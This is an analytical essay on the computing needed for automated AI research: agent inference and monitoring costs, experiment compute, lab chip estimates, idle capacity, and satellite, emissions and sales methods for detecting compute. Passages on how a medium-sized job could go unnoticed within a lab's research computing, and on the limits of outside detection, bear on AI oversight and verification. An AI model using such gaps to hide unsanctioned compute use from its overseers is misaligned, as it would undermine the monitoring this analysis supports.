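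OpenAI's spending could also reach the same scale if each researcher's use rose another fortyfold, as the median did between March and August. At the same prices, 1,000 researchers would then need at least 520,000 H100s and about 760 megawatts. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, partly because it started from such a small figure in March.

Better chips would reduce all these numbers. If Nvidia's newest generation does five times as much agent work per watt as the previous one (half the gain the company reported), 3 million agents would need 0.2 to 1.3 gigawatts. Companies may use part of that gain to run larger models or give each agent more time to reason.

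Monitoring the agents takes more computing. Dean assumed that a monitoring model uses a tenth as much computing per token as the models it watches and reads half of their tokens, which adds 5 per cent to the computing needed for inference. Park reports that Anthropic's monitors covered all agent activity on its systems in August. If the monitoring model read every token, it would add 10 per cent, or 52,000 to 310,000 GB300s for 3 million agents. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. With a hundred times as many agents and the same rates, people would have to review 5,000 a week.

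A shortage of human guidance could become a problem sooner. Suppose each of 30,000 agents finishes one task a day that would take a person four to eight hours, and half of the tasks need one intervention. Each of 1,000 researchers would then have to step in 15 times a day, which would take two and a half hours at ten minutes per intervention. With 300,000 agents, it would take each researcher 25 hours a day. A company could give its agents easier tasks or hire more people, but to use millions of agents on hard research, it would need models that require much less help.

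Dean assumed that during 2027 agents would go from coding better than any person to outperforming the best human researchers. Dean still kept the share of computing used to run them at 6 per cent, because a larger share would have left too few chips for their experiments.

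## The experiments that research agents launch

Dean wanted to save chips for experiments because the agents' ideas need to be tested. Testing an idea about how to train models usually means training a model, and a training run can use far more chips than the agent that started it.

Suppose an agent spends two hours writing a training script, then runs it on 64 H100s for 12 hours and monitors it until it finishes. The run takes 768 chip-hours. At 2.6 H100s per agent, the top of the range for Anthropic's agents, the agent itself uses 36 chip-hours over those 14 hours, about a twentieth as much as the run. In a ten-minute test on a single chip, the agent would use more than the experiment, so the total depends on the mix of experiments.

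If each of 30,000 agents kept one eight-chip server busy, their experiments would take 240,000 H100s and about 350 megawatts before cooling. That is three to eighteen times as many chips as running the agents would take. Many agents launch no experiments, so the real number could be much lower, though a few large training runs could raise it.

### Labour and compute

How many experiments a company will want depends on how much they add to the work of its researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

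Software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Software progress is how fast a company finds better ways to train and run models. Labour includes the work of people and agents, and R&D compute is the computing used to test their ideas.

If labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If compute also rises tenfold, progress is 10^0.55 × 10^0.45, or ten, times as fast. If only compute rises tenfold, progress is 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast.

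The formula makes an assumption about how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to labour and the elasticity is 1, a company looking for the cheapest mix raises its ratio of labour to compute by about 10 per cent. The increase is only about 5 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, because labour is then a poorer replacement.

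Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. A more general version allows other values:

Progress = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity | Labour ×10, compute fixed | Labour ×100, compute fixed | Both ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 10 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, progress can never be more than 2.2 times as fast as before, however many agents the company adds, but there is no ceiling if it is 1 or more. The choice of elasticity makes a moderate difference when labour rises tenfold and a very large one when it rises a hundredfold.

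Nobody knows how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research, partly because the answer depends on how one measures compute. Chips have become cheaper, but the largest models have also grown. If a company has ten times as many chips but its full-size training runs are also ten times larger, it can run no more full-size tests than before. Labour is a poor substitute for compute if only full-size tests produce reliable answers, but a much better one if small tests are nearly as good.

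### The case for a bottleneck

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, argues that AI companies are short of computing for experiments, not short of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much compute. In Greenblatt's formula, this would require an exponent of 0.70 for compute instead of 0.45.

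Agents also run on chips that could have run experiments. Inference Magazine concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

A company could speed up its research by using some of its experiment chips to run agents. Suppose it moves a tenth of them. With 90 per cent of the compute for experiments, progress falls to 0.9^0.45, or 95 per cent, of its former rate. The agents make up for this if they raise effective labour by 9 per cent, which they could do by writing code and fixing failed runs, without having any original ideas. If they double effective labour, progress is 40 per cent faster than before, despite the lost experiments. Moving half of the chips is harder to justify, because effective labour would have to rise by 76 per cent to break even.

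Companies with fewer chips provide better evidence for the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that they find it harder to run experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute would make software progress 35 per cent as fast, unless it could copy what others had found.

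### Better and smaller experiments

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives experiments about as much weight as labour, but argues that AI is already speeding up progress considerably. Extra labour can help even with a fixed number of chips, because researchers can get more out of each chip.

Research agents can get more useful results from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. If one tested idea in 20 works, a hundred tests produce five useful results. If agents reject most of the bad ideas beforehand, so that one in five of those they test works, a hundred tests produce 20. Inference Magazine accepts this in principle, and expects the bottleneck to loosen once an AI can predict which experiments will succeed better than the best human researchers can.

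Agents can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If such work halves a script's running time, the same chips can run twice as many tests.

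The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success. It compared two models, so it does not show how much either model helps compared with working alone. But agents are good at this kind of task, because a program can time the script and check that the results are still correct.

Testing ideas on smaller models would save even more compute, if the results carried over to larger ones. If each test used a hundredth of the compute, a company could try a hundred ideas with the compute it now uses for one. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Small tests could miss or underrate these innovations. The analysis also suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and some estimates could change almost tenfold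 under different assumptions.

Agents also need good ideas to test. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If a company handed those choices to agents whose ideas were worse, it would waste more of its experiments. If it couldn't trust the agents' conclusions, it would have to repeat the important experiments, which would use more chips.

### More experiments at OpenAI

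OpenAI reports that its researchers have been running more experiments, and the number per researcher reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing also grew, so agents do not necessarily deserve the credit. The number of experiments is a simple quotient:

Experiments per researcher = chip-hours for experiments ÷ (researchers × chip-hours per experiment)

More chips raise the number of experiments per researcher, and so do smaller experiments. If chip-hours doubled while experiments per researcher tripled and the number of researchers stayed the same, the average experiment used a third fewer chip-hours. Without all three figures, readers of the record cannot tell whether agents are using chips more efficiently or the company has more chips.

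The count also doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. If agents make it easy to launch a test, researchers may test ideas they would previously have rejected after a few minutes' thought. OpenAI itself expects progress to grow more slowly than such counts, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether research is getting faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

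METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When the index included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4.

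METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the assessment to mean that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

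Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, has calculated that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of model improvement. Models improve through both better software and larger training runs. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and training runs kept growing at the same rate, the pace of software progress would have to triple.

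If labour and experiments have equal exponents and experiment compute grows no faster, making research two to three times faster would require four to nine times as much effective labour, the square of the speedup. Greenblatt's exponents give 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

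These are very large numbers. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached this level. But if experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, a two- to threefold rise in each would be enough to explain METR's result.

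### How much of the acceleration came from chips

Tadepalli argues that this is probably what happened. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli thinks it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

The argument depends on how a company decides how many chips to buy. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra progress from one more chip is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI doubles effective labour, each extra chip adds more progress, and if the cost of an additional chip stays constant, the company gains by adding chips until compute has also doubled. Compute therefore rises in proportion to labour, and AI accounts for 55 per cent of their joint effect and compute for 45 per cent.

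Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, 36 per cent to compute and the remaining 20 per cent to other causes. If the shares apply on a logarithmic scale, a twofold acceleration is the product of a factor of 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from compute and 1.15 from other causes.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes two researchers METR interviewed. One said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Both remarks are consistent with a company running many more experiments because agents have made them easier to prepare.

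According to Barlark, METR also reported that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli believes this is true only because Anthropic can keep adding chips. If so, METR's finding does not mean that agents can do without the additional chips.

The argument is weaker if extra chips are hard to get. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training or customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 per cent if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that constant costs would justify. Tadepalli considers such slow adjustment implausible because AI companies constantly monitor how they divide their chips.

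AI would also get more of the credit if labour's exponent were larger. But Tadepalli thinks the exponent is, if anything, below 0.55, because companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute.

This shows what a well-run company would have done, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic did. Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, so its experiment compute has probably grown a great deal. But steady growth was already part of the earlier rate of progress. Compute growth could explain an acceleration only if it had sped up, and Anthropic has published no figures that show whether it did. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

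Part of the disagreement may be about accounting. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of additional experiments, since the extra compute became useful only because AI had made researchers more productive. In that case, both can be right. The experiments count toward the compute footprint of automated research either way.

### Moving chips or adding them

A company that automates research can keep its experiment compute fixed, move chips from other uses to experiments, or add new chips. Suppose it has the equivalent of a million H100s and uses 60 per cent for customers, 30 per cent for training the next model and 10 per cent for experiments, which is Inference Magazine's very rough guess at the split. Suppose also that agents triple its effective labour. The table leaves out the chips that run the agents, and its last column uses Greenblatt's formula.

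| Choice | Customers | Training | Experiments | Total | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| Keep the same division | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.8 |
| Take chips from customers | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 |
| Take chips from training | 600,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 |
| Add chips | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 3 |

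The company can make research 80 per cent faster without moving or buying any chips for experiments. To triple the speed of research, it needs 200,000 more H100s for experiments. Taking them from customers would cut the service by a third, and taking them from training would cut the next model's computing by two-thirds. Buying them would add about 290 megawatts to the company's power demand, before cooling.

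The last column overstates the benefit of taking chips from training, because it includes only software progress and a smaller training run would produce a weaker model. Taking chips from customers would reduce revenue. A company with enough money would therefore prefer to buy more chips, so automated research would raise demand for them. If agents learned to choose experiments well or test ideas on much smaller models, the company might get most of the benefit with the chips it already had.

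Tadepalli argues that if experiments play a large role, the case for limiting R&D compute is stronger. In Greenblatt's formula, halving experiment compute slows software progress by 27 per cent if labour stays the same. The effect would be larger if labour were a poor substitute for compute.

For a company that is already expanding quickly, the extra demand may fit within its existing plans. If the company in the table quadrupled its number of chips in a year, as Anthropic has been quadrupling its spending, it would add 3 million chips. The 200,000 it needed for experiments would be 7 per cent of those.

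## The capacity already in place

Whether 200,000 extra chips would attract attention depends on how many a company already runs and what it does with them. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026.

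### Serving customers and doing research

Research and development took most of the $8.9 billion (more than $4.5 billion). The serving load, the inference a company runs for its customers, took an estimated "less than a third" (less than $3 billion), according to Downing.

Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.286 billion, so on average each dollar of revenue required at most 18 cents of computing. At that ratio, a $20,000 search uses about $3,700 of computing, or 1,200 chip-hours at $3 each. Seven H100s could do that in a week, well below the earlier upper limit of 40. But the average covers every product Anthropic sells, and a search with very long inputs could need more.

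The split probably changed little in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion. If serving still cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, it came to at most $3.1 billion, again just under a third of the quarter's total, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion.

OpenAI has far more users, around a billion, and uses a larger share of its computing to serve them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs of new models.

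At Anthropic, then, there is more room for unusual work to go unnoticed in research than in serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending in early 2026, fewer than 400,000 served customers and more than about 600,000 did research. A job that used 6,000 chips would have taken up at most 1 per cent of those used for research.

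Research work is also more varied. The serving load consists mainly of requests to a few released models, and each request comes from a paid account. An analyst can compare the load with revenue, as above, and ask questions if the two diverge. Research computing includes large training runs, thousands of small tests and internal agents, which used at most half of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. These jobs start and stop at irregular times, and nobody outside the company pays for them.

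This matters most for medium-sized and large uses. A search that needs seven chips could just as easily run as an ordinary customer's job, since it would use about one in every 57,000 chips of a 400,000-chip serving load.

Shares of spending are only a rough guide to shares of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that short-term contracts accounted for $5 billion, about half, of Anthropic's third-quarter costs. Chips on such contracts are expensive, so if Anthropic used most of them to serve customers, serving took a smaller share of its chips than of its spending.

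### Computing by developer

Epoch AI has made similar estimates of chip numbers for the five developers that probably have the most computing. Each estimate has a range that Epoch AI thinks is 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
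| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its data centres |

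The Anthropic estimate starts from a leaked OpenAI memo for investors, which credited its competitor with 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. Epoch AI therefore used a blended figure of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI's figure is more reliable because the company disclosed its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also calculated OpenAI's figure from reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

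It is hard to decide which of Google's and Meta's chips to count. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and perhaps 69 per cent of them were running. It used some for advertising and search, and rented others to customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 46 per cent of the running chips, but considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. Meta's AI lab has to share chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

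The ranges are wide compared with most of the uses discussed so far. Anthropic's range spans 875,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the highest throughput estimate for its 30,000 agents. The company could add or remove all of those agents and still be well within the range.

The world's chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The table's total of 6.1 million is 38 per cent of the higher figure and 51 per cent of the lower. The 51 per cent is a little too high, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing. Smaller developers, companies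 running open models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics used much of the rest.

These figures are now almost a year old. In the first half of 2026, Amazon added about 200,000 H100-equivalents to the Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000. Adding these to December's 1.19 million gives 1.67 million, excluding part of the newer Colossus 2 and any other additions. With that many chips, the third quarter's spending works out to about $2.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to the $3 used throughout these estimates. The hourly price would be lower if Anthropic had more chips.

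### China

China has far less domestic capacity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing as Nvidia. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, less computing than Anthropic alone had three months earlier. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of the older, weaker 910B.

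The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and type of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its equipment can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The estimate leaves out a third zone of the campus, where nearly identical buildings had few or no cooling towers.

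Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image water vapour was rising from a cooling tower, and in another the fan blades had coloured ghosts, which appear when the fans move while the satellite takes its picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating by August. They estimated that these three contained about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, based on Huawei's sales and an assumed four months between sale and use.

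Horinger's computing comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent as much computing as Colossus 2, the largest in the world. It also uses power less efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its three buildings draw about 170 megawatts, which gives 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Anthropic's chips provide almost twice as much computing per megawatt.

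Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start operating around 22 December and raise the total to 104,000. A fifth, which Huawei is still building, would bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

Chinese companies also use computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access to foreign cloud services at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than the combined computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. The forecast depends on foreign data centres continuing to accept Chinese customers, which US licensing rules can restrict. Rented capacity would be little use for classified work, because a foreign operator controls the machines.

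A use that would be tiny for an American company could therefore be substantial in China. The Navier–Stokes search needed roughly 19,000 H100s, or about 1 per cent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. It would have taken almost a quarter of Horinger's capacity.

### Idle chips

Companies don't use all their chips all the time. If enough are idle, a new use may not require adding chips or using anyone else's. Epoch AI counts the chips a developer has available, whether or not they are in use, so its estimates don't show how many are idle.

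Demand probably follows the working day and week, at least for coding and office work, but there is little public evidence on how large these swings are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Anthropic's slower growth in that quarter is weak evidence of a seasonal cycle, because Mowshowitz also thinks its models had lost ground to competitors then.

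An invented example can still show how much of its idle capacity a company could use. Suppose a company uses 400,000 chips to serve customers. During the 60 working hours of the week, 85 per cent of them are busy, and during the other 108 hours, 45 per cent are. The company always keeps 15 per cent free in case of failures or sudden demand.

| | Working day (60 hours) | Nights and weekends (108 hours) | Weekly average |
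|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 340,000 | 180,000 | 237,000 |
| Reserve | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Free for other work | 0 | 160,000 | 103,000 |

Averaged over a week, 163,000 chips are idle, or 41 per cent of the total. The company needs 60,000 of them as a reserve and can use the other 103,000 only for work that stops every morning. A search can stop each morning, but agents that have to run around the clock could not use these chips during the day.

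Real usage may vary less over the day. OpenAI has users all over the world, so it is always daytime for some of them. A company can also let its own researchers use idle chips at night, and any other use would then have to displace that research.

Even chips with spare capacity at the right time may be hard to use. When demand falls, the chips serving a model may run smaller batches, with the weights still in memory. A search with the same model can fill the empty places in those batches using almost no extra chip time. But a training experiment needs whole chips, so the company would first have to move the remaining customers onto fewer machines.

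The usefulness of free chips also depends on their location and type. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at many sites, and software written for one kind must be adapted to run on another. A thousand free chips at each of twenty sites could handle many separate searches, but they would be a poor substitute for 20,000 linked chips in a training run. Anthropic also pays for chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer Claude to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and notes that a developer may be unable to switch such chips to research.

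At the end of 2025, chips equivalent to 4 to 8 million H100s had been sold but were not running. They were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, so they were not usable spare capacity. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, once needed about three months to install new hardware and later cut this to weeks. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

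Horinger has another kind of spare capacity, empty racks. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 per cent of its racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Filling the rest would raise the computing in the three operating buildings from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents without new construction, but Huawei would have to supply the chips.

### Renting out spare chips

A company with more chips than it needs can rent them to others. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026. Besides its agreement with Anthropic, it has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and it has a smaller deal with the startup Reflection. Epoch AI presumes the chips for Google are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100s. Together with Colossus 1, they would make up 40 per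 cent of SpaceX's mid-2026 total.

Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times what buyers paid on three-year contracts in August 2025, which suggests that spare chips were scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip prices had risen by about 30 per cent during the year. Bogaart and colleagues also describe an analysis in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

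Some smaller companies nevertheless have too many chips. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). This can happen even during a general shortage, because a startup can misjudge its own needs.

At Google's price, the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term contracts in the third quarter would have rented about 500,000 H100-equivalents for the whole quarter. Anthropic may have paid a higher or lower price, but the estimate shows how much computing a rich company can obtain without waiting for its own data centres. However, a company that rents out its chips can't use them itself until the contract ends.

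Spare capacity could grow if demand falls short of expectations. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending on computing, more than 22 years' worth at the third quarter's rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and could give them to its researchers at little additional cost.

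### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI puts the growth of Anthropic's computing budget at fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a 92-fold increase over the roughly 3.1 years between the midpoints of the two periods, or about 4.3-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's rounded figure.

According to press reports, the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and 2.7 times as much, $6.8 billion, in 2025. Its spending grew faster in the first half of 2026, to 3.8 times the level of a year earlier. The number of chips need not have grown at the same rate, because better chips make each unit of computing cheaper while a shortage makes it more expensive. OpenAI's spending, for example, has been tripling each year, but its computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

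Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, while its capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. It weighted the chips by 8-bit arithmetic for the first figure and by its Inference Performance Index for the second. The ratio of the two figures is 1.8, so the average unit of arithmetic became 1.8 times as useful for agents. Because both figures are based on sales, the capacity in operation lags a few months behind them.

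Raw computing power grew somewhat more slowly than its average since 2022, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts at about 3.3-fold a year. Still, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

A use of fixed size becomes harder to notice as total capacity grows. An agent workforce that needs 1 per cent of the world's capacity for agent work would need about 0.2 per cent a year later if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year. The workforce is likely to grow too, however.

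Anthropic and OpenAI have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 per cent within five. Until then, they can expand partly by renting chips that other companies would have used. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry builds new capacity.

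## What an outsider can observe

Epoch AI made most of these capacity estimates without access to the companies' machines. It finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing and cost. Outsiders can judge fairly well from this evidence how much computing a site has, but to learn what the chips are doing, they need records that only cloud providers and AI companies hold.

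### Satellite images

Analysts recognise AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The chillers stand on roofs or beside the buildings, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the size of the cooling units and the number and diameter of their fans. TechSpot reports that the estimate can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

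Computing is harder to estimate than power because it depends on which chips a data center uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with 237 megawatts for its computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and computing 4.5-fold, presumably because Google would install newer chips, so an analyst who looked only at the cooling would miss most of the growth in computing.

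Small sites are difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, a data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are many more buildings to check. Because the limit is on power, the computing that fits under it grows with each generation of chips. Excluding the power used for cooling, ten megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s, or 4,800 GB200s, which do as much arithmetic as 12,100 H100s.

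Images of new buildings give early warning, since construction starts long before the chips do any work. It is harder to see whether an existing building is running. Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour and moving fans at Horinger, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests thermal imaging, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. It also says that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

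Other analysts cannot easily repeat this work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, while Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images.

### Power connections

Permits and grid connections show how much power a site could use, which may be much more than its chips need. For example, the gas plant that supplies SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 1,771 megawatts of turbines installed by August 2026, according to state records cited in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). The data centre's computing needed nearly 1,000 megawatts in July. Anyone who assumed that every turbine ran at full power for the chips would have overestimated their demand by about three-quarters.

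Permits can also come late. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for the plant in March 2026, but SpaceX had been running temporary ones since late 2025 and had 69 on the site by August.

Gauld and colleagues used the plant's exhaust to see when it was running. A NASA satellite instrument called TEMPO measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, but a single reading is too noisy to show one plant's plume. The team rotated the readings so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. It then tested the method on seven power plants that have their own emission monitors, found that the satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, and corrected for that.

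The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and averaged 870 ± 165 from March to mid-August. Emissions are better evidence of actual operation than a permit. They rose more slowly than installed capacity, which suggests that SpaceX was not running all its turbines.

The method works only for large plants with dirty exhaust. If SpaceX had used the cleaner turbines in its permit, the plant would have emitted about 47 kilograms an hour, and Gauld and colleagues could not have detected it. Even without emission controls, a 100-megawatt plant would emit only about 93 kilograms an hour at their estimated rate, well within the error of the first detection. A data centre that takes its electricity from the grid has no such plume.

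An electricity meter would show directly how much power a site uses, if the site's owner or the utility shared the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as usable today for finding large clusters. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often the method would raise false alarms.

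### Chip purchases

Nvidia often discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI uses these shares to estimate how many chips each big buyer has. It interprets "large cloud providers" as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" as those four plus Meta. The disclosures accompany quarterly results, and Epoch AI assumes that several months pass between the sale of a chip and its use.

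Sales records cover many chips whose locations analysts cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

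The map has since improved. Four of the sites that Epoch AI now lists hold the equivalent of 3.2 million H100s together, which is more than 15 per cent of 20.2 million (about 3 million). The world's stock of chips has also grown, so many chips are still in unidentified buildings.

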